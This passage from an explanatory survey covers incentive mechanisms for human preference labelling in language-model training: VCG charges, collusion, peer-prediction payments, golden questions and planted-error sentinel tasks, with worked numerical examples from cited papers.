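Groups pay large charges even when they report truthfully. In the first case, the group paid nearly four-fifths of what the model was worth to it because the other two groups wanted something quite different. In the second case, claiming a size of 6 instead of 4 had no effect because the platform still chose the same model from its set.

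A group loses very little by telling a small lie. Sun and colleagues also generated 100,000 random cases with five groups and ten responses, in which one group raised its score for its favourite response and lowered its score for its least favourite. A shift of 0.1 raised the model's value to the group by 0.018 on average but left the group 0.0056 worse off after the charge. A shift of 0.001 raised the value by 0.0011 and left the group only 0.00001 worse off. A group that cares even slightly more about the model than was assumed in setting the charge would therefore tell a small lie.

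In all these tests, the researchers chose the lies and applied them to existing reward models. The results show how much groups could gain without charges and how large the charges would be, but not whether people would understand the scheme well enough to be honest under it.

### Clients, contractors and ability to pay

A hospital that will use the model for years has a reason to pay for influence over its training, but a contractor who labels for an afternoon usually doesn't. Under VCG, participants report how much each outcome is worth to them. A contractor who will never use the model would truthfully report that both responses are worth zero, so the developers would learn nothing about which is better, even though the mechanism is working as designed. If the contractor instead reports a preference for the response they think is better, they may have to pay if their report changes the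 outcome.

Clients are better suited to these charges, but the charges may not cover the platform's costs. In another of Sun and colleagues' simulations, with groups of 3, 1 and 4, the honest helpfulness group paid nothing because its report had not changed the outcome. In an extreme auction example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder offers $2 billion for a pair of radio licences, two others offer $2 billion for one licence each, and the seller collects nothing under VCG. Ausubel and Milgrom consider low revenue decisive against VCG for most practical purposes. A platform could add an access fee, but Sun and colleagues show that no fixed fee, however small, is sure to leave every group better off, because a group whose favourite response remains very rare after training gets almost nothing from the model.

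The values must also be in money, and few people know what a slightly better chatbot answer is worth to them. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers named amounts quickly, but the amounts were hypothetical. Sun and colleagues avoid the question by giving each group member scores on a common scale and treating a unit of score as a unit of money. But if a group has five members who would each pay twice that rate, it does best by claiming to have ten. The reported size then measures willingness to pay, and the platform can no longer use it as a headcount.

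Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so charges protect a minority with stronger preferences only if its members can afford them. In the college-admissions example, suppose a student would gain $5,000 from a Pell Grant but has only $20 to spend, and ten richer users would each pay $5 to avoid reading about it. To win, she would have to pay $50, which she doesn't have.

### Collusion and false accounts

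VCG guarantees that no participant can gain by lying alone, but two participants can still gain by lying together. Suppose Ben and Carla value B at only 1 each, so that A should win by 3 to 2. If both claim 4, B wins by 8 to 3. Neither pays anything, because B would still have won if just one of them had been left out. Ausubel and Milgrom describe the same problem in auctions for radio licences, where two bidders who should lose can both win at a price of zero.

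Ben and Carla need to trust each other, because if Carla goes back to her honest claim of 1, B still wins, but Ben pays 2 for something worth 1 to him. One person with two accounts doesn't need to trust anyone. Splitting a claim across accounts can save money even when the parts add up to the participant's true value. A hospital that values B at 4, against Ana's 3 for A, pays 3 as a single client. If it registers as two departments that value B at 2 each, it pays 1 for each, or 2 in total.

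*Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that collusion is less of a threat in auctions, where colluders bid low to reduce prices and do substantial damage only in large coalitions. That result doesn't carry over to a shared model. Only one colluder can win a given item at auction, but Ben and Carla both benefit when B wins, and the two of them are enough to do substantial damage.

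*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) describes an alternative that resists collusion. The organiser takes the reports one at a time and calculates how each changes what every other participant can expect to gain. Anyone whose prospects improve pays the reporter the difference, and the reporter compensates anyone whose prospects worsen. In one example, three people each value a project at −6 or 10 with equal chances. An honest participant expects to gain 3, whatever the other two do. Since this is a third of the largest total the group can expect, a coalition can't expect to gain at an honest outsider's expense. But participants' preferences must be independent of one another, and the organiser must know in advance how likely each preference is. Developers collect labels largely because they don't have that information.

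### Offsetting the charges with a flat fee

To make hired labellers willing to take a job that charges them, a developer can pay everyone a fee that exceeds the likely charges. The charges would then look to the labellers like deductions from a bonus. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each get a fee of 5 and value the responses as before. Ben and Carla keep 4 after their charges, and Ana keeps all 5. If Ana lies to make A win, she gets the fee of 5 and a response worth 3 to her, but pays 4, which leaves her with 4. Lying still leaves her 1 worse off, as it did without the fee. More generally, Csóka states that the organiser can add any amount that depends only on the other participants' reports.

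The developer must still choose the fee before knowing the charges, and it can't refund each labeller's own charge, since labellers could then lie without paying for it. It also can't always share out the money it collects. Csóka cites a theorem by Green and Laffont that, in general, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the best outcome and have payments that add up to zero. A company can keep the surplus, but then it profits from higher charges. If it secretly added a fake labeller who valued A at 0.9, B would still win, and Ben and Carla would pay 1.9 each instead of 1. They couldn't detect this without seeing everyone else's reports.

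A fee also makes false accounts more attractive, because each account earns it. It doesn't help the developer learn what a better response is worth to anyone, or help a poor user outbid rich ones. A contractor with no stake in the model gets the same fee for reporting zero on every pair, so the developer has to tie pay to agreement or accuracy to get such contractors to read the responses.

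## Paying labellers by comparison with each other or with checked answers

For a contractor who will never use the model, utility is pay minus the effort of reading the responses. The developer can make reading worthwhile by basing pay on how a labeller's reports compare with answers the developer has checked, which is expensive, or with other labellers' reports. Economists call the second approach peer prediction. Rawat lists it as one way to get truthful opinions when nobody can immediately observe the right answer.

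### Paying for agreement

The simplest way to pay labellers by comparison with each other is to pay 1 whenever two of them choose the same response. Suppose the majority is equally likely to favour either response in a pair, and each labeller independently shares the majority's preference 80% of the time. Two honest labellers then agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of pairs. If both always choose the first response, they agree on every pair without reading any of them.

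Honesty may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the majority favours the first response in 90% of pairs, perhaps because it always comes from a stronger model. A labeller who prefers the second response in some pair should still expect a colleague to choose the first with probability 0.62, so choosing the first pays better than answering honestly.

In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction in which the labeller still gets 1 for matching a colleague on the same pair, but loses 1 if their report on that pair matches the colleague's report on a different pair. People who always choose the first response now earn 1 − 1 = 0, while honest labellers in the balanced example average 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. In the lopsided example, the labeller who prefers the second response expects 0.12 for saying so and −0.12 for choosing the first, because two people rarely match on an unpopular answer by chance.

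The correction assumes that pairs are interchangeable. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, point out that they are not, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably also prefer A to C. They base payments on these links between comparisons.

### A bonus and a penalty

Suppose Isabel compares responses A and B. The developer finds a third response to the same prompt, C, and two colleagues who have judged it. Julia has compared C with B, and Karl has compared C with A. Code Isabel's report as +1 if she chooses A and −1 if she chooses B. Code Julia's and Karl's reports as +1 if they choose C and −1 otherwise. Isabel receives

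payment = (Isabel × Julia) − (Isabel × Karl).

The first product is a bonus for matching Julia, and the second is a penalty for matching Karl. If Isabel prefers A to B, she has some reason to think that A is strong and B is weak. She should therefore expect C to beat B more often than it beats A, so +1 is more likely to match Julia's report than Karl's.

| Julia chooses | Karl chooses | Isabel's pay for choosing A | Isabel's pay for choosing B |
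|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | 2 | −2 |
| B over C | C over A | −2 | 2 |
| C over B | C over A | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | 0 | 0 |

In the top two rows, the colleagues' choices rank C between A and B. Isabel earns 2 if she agrees with that ranking and loses 2 if she contradicts it. When the colleagues rank C above both or below both, their choices don't imply an order for A and B, so she gets nothing.

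Suppose all six rankings of the three responses are equally likely at the start. The better response wins 70% of comparisons between neighbours in the ranking and 85% of those between top and bottom. If everyone is honest, Isabel matches Julia 57% of the time and Karl 43%, so she averages 0.27 per comparison. Clicking at random would earn her zero, and reversing her preference would lose her 0.27. The developer can add 2 to every payment so that nobody ever owes money. (Chen and colleagues suggest adding 1, which would leave some payments negative.)

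### What the guarantee requires

The payment relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, they must choose A over C more often than they choose A over B or B over C. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this whenever the scores differ, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps.

The payment can fail even if people choose A over C more than half the time. In a counterexample from Chen and colleagues, the better response wins 90% of comparisons between responses ranked next to each other but only 60% of those between the top and bottom responses, so honest labellers would lose 0.21 per comparison on average. The payment still works if the better response wins every comparison with the same probability, as with the labeller in the first section who holds 0.6 for all three pairs.

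When these conditions hold, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, so a labeller with honest colleagues earns less on average by reporting anything else. Chen and colleagues also consider groups in which everyone uses the same dishonest strategy. If the strategy ignores the responses, Isabel is as likely to match Karl as she is to match Julia, and everyone's average payment is zero. If everyone reports the reverse of what they prefer, every match stays a match, so they earn as much as honest labellers. No other strategy shared by the whole group is an equilibrium. Groups whose members follow different strategies might earn more, but they would need complicated coordination.

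The labellers must also be alike enough that anyone's choices could have come from anyone else. Chen and colleagues think this is reasonable for judgments of chatbot answer quality but not for political opinions. Suppose 70% of labellers rank the responses one way and 30% rank them the opposite way, with the same noise as before. A labeller who knows they are in the minority expects to lose 0.11 per comparison by being honest and to gain 0.11 by reporting the majority's preference.

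Each labeller needs to judge only one pair, but the developer also needs the linked comparisons. Chen and colleagues show that adding them makes any set of comparisons at most six times larger. A dataset with only two responses per prompt contains no linked comparisons, so the developer would have to generate a third response.

### Tests on sushi and music

Chen and colleagues first applied the payment to a Japanese survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They chose 249 women of similar age and regional background who had spent more than 300 seconds on their rankings, to avoid serious violations of transitivity. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other respondents at random, calculated the payment, and averaged it over 100 draws. More than 75% of the women would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered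 at random. A woman who answered at random while the others kept their real rankings would also have earned less. Further tests with less similar respondents gave comparable results.

The second dataset covered 1,892 users of the music website Last.fm and was used to test a different version of the payment. Each user reports whether they listen to an artist, gets a bonus for matching a friend and pays a penalty for matching someone who isn't a friend. For Lady Gaga, the most popular artist, over 76% of users would have earned a positive amount by reporting honestly, with an average of 0.37. With random reports, the average was close to zero. This supports the general idea that a bonus and a penalty work when one colleague is more likely to agree than another, but the test didn't involve comparisons.

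No labeller in either dataset was paid this way. The tests show that the payment would have rewarded the recorded answers more than random ones, but not whether labellers working for it would find a strategy that earns more than honesty, such as guessing the popular choice.

### Agreement on whole rankings

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to paying for plain agreement, but ask labellers to rank several responses. For each pair of responses, a labeller earns 1 if another labeller ranked the pair in the same order and loses 1 if not. Three responses form three pairs, so the payment for comparison with one other labeller ranges from −3 to 3.

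Paying for plain agreement failed in the lopsided example because labellers knew in advance which response would be popular. The new paper assumes that labellers don't know this and that each is more likely to perceive two responses in the right order than in the reverse. A labeller who prefers A should then expect a colleague to prefer A too, as in the balanced example, where honest labellers agreed 68% of the time. Each pair of responses adds its own term to the payment, so an honest ranking maximises all the terms at once.

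Unlike *Carrot and Stick*, this approach allows some labellers to be more reliable than others. It also works with other kinds of report, such as a list of the best three responses or a sorting into good, borderline and bad. However, at least two people must judge every pair that counts towards pay, whereas *Carrot and Stick* can pay Isabel even if nobody else compares A with B.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) also offers a stronger honesty guarantee than most peer-prediction results, which concern average pay. The paper notes that real payment rules and people's utilities often aren't linear, so it requires stochastic dominance, which means that honesty gives at least as good a chance as any lie of earning more than any given amount. A labeller who must score above a cut-off to keep the job then has no reason to lie, whereas under Hao and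 Duan's weights a cut-off could reward exaggeration.

Chen and colleagues prove stochastic dominance by correcting a false ranking one step at a time. Each step swaps two neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order, which changes only that comparison. The swap raises the payment if more of the other labellers agree with the corrected order than disagree, and lowers it if more disagree. A majority of any given size is at least as likely to agree as to disagree, so each swap improves the labeller's chances of a higher payment. Repeating the swaps eventually produces the honest ranking.

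If colleagues have ranked only some of the responses, the developer must pay according to one colleague drawn at random. Suppose a labeller believes that response 1 is better than 2 and 2 is better than 3. One accurate colleague has compared 1 with 2, and another has compared 1 with 3. The honest ranking disagrees with both if 1 is really the worst response, as it is in two of the six possible rankings. The false ranking 2, 1, 3 disagrees with both only if the true order is 3, 1, 2. If the developer added up the scores from both colleagues, the honest ranking would therefore be more likely than the false one to earn the lowest amount.

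In simulations with 25 labellers and 30 items, honest rankings were more likely than random ones to exceed any given level of pay. On the sushi rankings, honest reports generally earned more, but not at every level, so real tastes only partly fit the assumptions. Adding more random swaps to one person's sushi ranking steadily lowered that person's average payment. In the simulations with many items, the payment also tracked a report's accuracy better than the other methods did, including the bonus and penalty of *Carrot and Stick*.

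Labellers who all submit the same fixed ranking would still earn the maximum. Chen and colleagues address this by shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each person, so that a rule like "always put the first one on top" no longer gives everyone the same ranking. They prove that labellers then earn the most only when everyone reports honestly or everyone reverses their rankings. But labellers can still agree to rank responses by a visible feature such as length, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their payment doesn't work well in such cases.

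### Shortcuts that labellers share

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, had already argued that this weakness is unavoidable. Their setting was students grading one another's essays. Students can all see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If a payment depends only on reports, and the developer doesn't know the probabilities behind them, the payment can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. Gao and colleagues prove that for any such payment there are situations in which everyone would be better off using a shortcut such as length.

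Suppose that, in the earlier examples, length is unrelated to quality and the longer response comes first half the time. If everyone chooses the longer response, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment gives them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per pair, compared with 0.18 for honest labellers. *Carrot and Stick* also pays more for this shortcut than for honesty, 0.67 compared with 0.27, because a ranking by length contains no noise. This doesn't contradict the paper's equilibrium result, which assumes that a labeller can base their answers only on their own preference.

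Gao and colleagues propose occasional checks instead of comparing labellers with each other. With some probability, a trusted evaluator also judges the item, and the labeller's pay depends on whether the two judgments agree. Otherwise the labeller gets a fixed amount. Other labellers' reports never affect the payment, so honest work can be a dominant strategy.

Suppose a match with the evaluator pays 1 and careful reading costs the labeller 0.05 per pair. A careful labeller matches the evaluator 77% of the time, and someone who picks the longer response matches 50% of the time. Careful reading is worthwhile if

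(chance of a check) × (0.77 − 0.50) ≥ 0.05,

so the developer must check about 19% of pairs. With a bonus of 10, it would need to check only 2%.

Adding peer prediction on the unchecked pairs increases the number of checks needed. If the developer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment on those pairs, it must check 63% of all pairs before honest work pays everyone more than the shortcut. The checks must offset both the effort of reading and the higher pay that the shortcut earns through comparison with colleagues. Gao and colleagues prove that, for every suitable peer-prediction method they knew of, checks alone need no more trusted judgements than a combined scheme. *Carrot and Stick* is newer, but it also pays more for the shortcut in this example, so the same argument applies.

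Evidence on how people behave is limited. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported honestly under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. They had also used checks with a flat reward in a large university class over three years and found that this worked well.

### Golden questions

A developer can mix in pairs whose answers it already knows, called golden questions, instead of checking labels afterwards. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies this for preference labels. In one version of the model, a labeller chooses what share of pairs to read carefully and answers the rest by tossing a coin. The developer can't see this share, so it uses n golden questions to estimate it and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

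If labellers' effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging one would shrink exponentially as n grows. But a labeller who knows the pass mark will adjust their effort to it. Suppose there are 100 golden questions, a careful reader always gets them right, and the pass mark is 85. Someone who reads only 80% of the pairs and guesses the rest gets 90 right on average and still passes 96% of the time. If the developer raises the mark to make labellers work harder, more of them end up close to it, where luck decides who gets the bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that, as a result, the developer's loss compared with observing effort directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

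Paying for each correct golden answer works better than a single bonus when there are many questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, prove that paying per answer makes the loss shrink at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of questions, and that no payment rule improves on that rate. Going from 100 to 400 questions cuts the loss to 25% of its original size, compared with 44% under the single bonus.

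A good golden question looks like any other pair and has an answer that nearly everyone accepts. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations* suggests finding such questions by having experts review the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of six preference datasets, the model agreed with the recorded labels for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred questions, because labellers can learn to recognise a small set.

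The researchers then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were golden, and earned a bonus of half their base pay for getting both golden pairs right. For half the participants, the golden pairs came with an explicit instruction, such as "please select Response 2". For the other half, the golden pairs looked like ordinary ones.

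| Type of golden question | Accuracy on other pairs, people who passed | Accuracy on other pairs, people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless labellers better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. The other pairs all had fairly clear answers, so we can learn little from the results about close calls.

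### When an AI suggests the answer

Labelling platforms increasingly show workers an AI's answer and ask them to correct it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, examine what this does to pay based on accuracy. The AI is wrong with probability p. A labeller who exerts effort e catches an error with probability q(e), so the final answer is correct with probability

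1 − p(1 − q(e)).

Effort improves a label only when the AI's suggestion is wrong. When the AI's error rate p is low, a labeller who accepts every suggestion is almost always right, so extra effort hardly affects their pay.

Suppose q(e) = e, effort costs the labeller e²/2, and each correct answer pays R. Effort e then raises the labeller's expected pay by Rpe, so they choose e = Rp to maximize Rpe − e²/2. If the developer wants them to catch half of the AI's errors, e must be 0.5, so R must be 0.5/p.

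| AI error rate | Pay needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

The labeller's effort costs 0.125 in every row. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment based on accuracy avoids the problem, whether it uses bonuses for high scores, random checks or comparisons with colleagues. More complicated rules can slow the growth in pay, but pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero. The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. With an AI error rate of 1%, a fine of 50 for each wrong answer would produce the same effort with an expected fine of only 0.25 per task, but few contractors would accept such terms.

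Golden questions that a reward model has selected are especially vulnerable to copying. They are the pairs on which an AI is most confident and usually right, so a labeller who copies a similar AI's answers will probably pass.

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors. On a small random share ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks, the developer deliberately shows a wrong suggestion and pays a bonus b to anyone who corrects it. Labellers know the share and the bonus in advance, but not which tasks are sentinels. In the example, the labeller's best effort becomes ρb, regardless of the AI's accuracy. With 5% sentinel tasks and a bonus of 10, the labeller catches half of all errors, and the scheme costs the developer an average of 0.25 per task.

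The planted errors must look like real ones. The developer can alter the AI's answer or reuse past mistakes that people have already corrected. Past mistakes are more convincing but limited in number. If labellers are using a chatbot that the developer doesn't control, the developer can add tasks on which such systems tend to fail, though this makes the data less typical. Sentinel tasks also use up labelling time without producing new labels.

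Yin and colleagues tested the remedy, combined with a method for choosing which items to label, on a US election survey and a protein dataset. The combination reached the same statistical precision as the comparison methods for about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the proteins. These savings come from simulations in which labellers follow the assumed formulas for effort. Real workers might be more diligent than the formulas imply, or might learn to recognise the sentinels.

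### Checking a matter of taste

One golden question on Prolific was about how to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention, and most people would agree on which response was safer. A choice between a warm tone and a brisk one has no agreed answer, so the developer can only compare the labeller's choice with another person's.

*How Humans Help LLMs* shows how little that comparison can reveal. If labellers choose the first response with probability p and an expert chooses it with probability pₑ, a careful labeller agrees with the expert with probability

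1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2).

When both probabilities are 0.95, they agree 90.5% of the time. When both are 0.6, they agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin. Distinguishing 52% from 50% with a 5% risk of error each way would take nearly 7,000 checks. On three of four real datasets, the researchers estimate that even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 checks per labeller. A developer that could pay for that many expert judgements might as well have the experts do the labelling.

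Liu and colleagues therefore suggest showing labellers some pairs twice and paying them for consistency. If a careful labeller repeats their choice 95% of the time, a few dozen repeated pairs are enough to distinguish them from someone who clicks at random. But Liu and colleagues assume that careless labellers choose at random. Like the consistency filters in the section on averaging, this payment can favour someone with a fixed habit, such as always picking the longer response, over an honest labeller with a slight preference.

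A developer can avoid judging taste by using golden questions only where the answer is clear and paying a flat amount for everything else. Labellers can't tell which pairs affect their bonus until they have read them, and by then they have done most of the work. On a contested pair, an honest choice takes no more effort than a false one and pays the same. This gives contractors a reason to read, but it doesn't restrain labellers who want to influence the model. They can answer the golden questions correctly, collect the full bonus and exaggerate on every contested pair.
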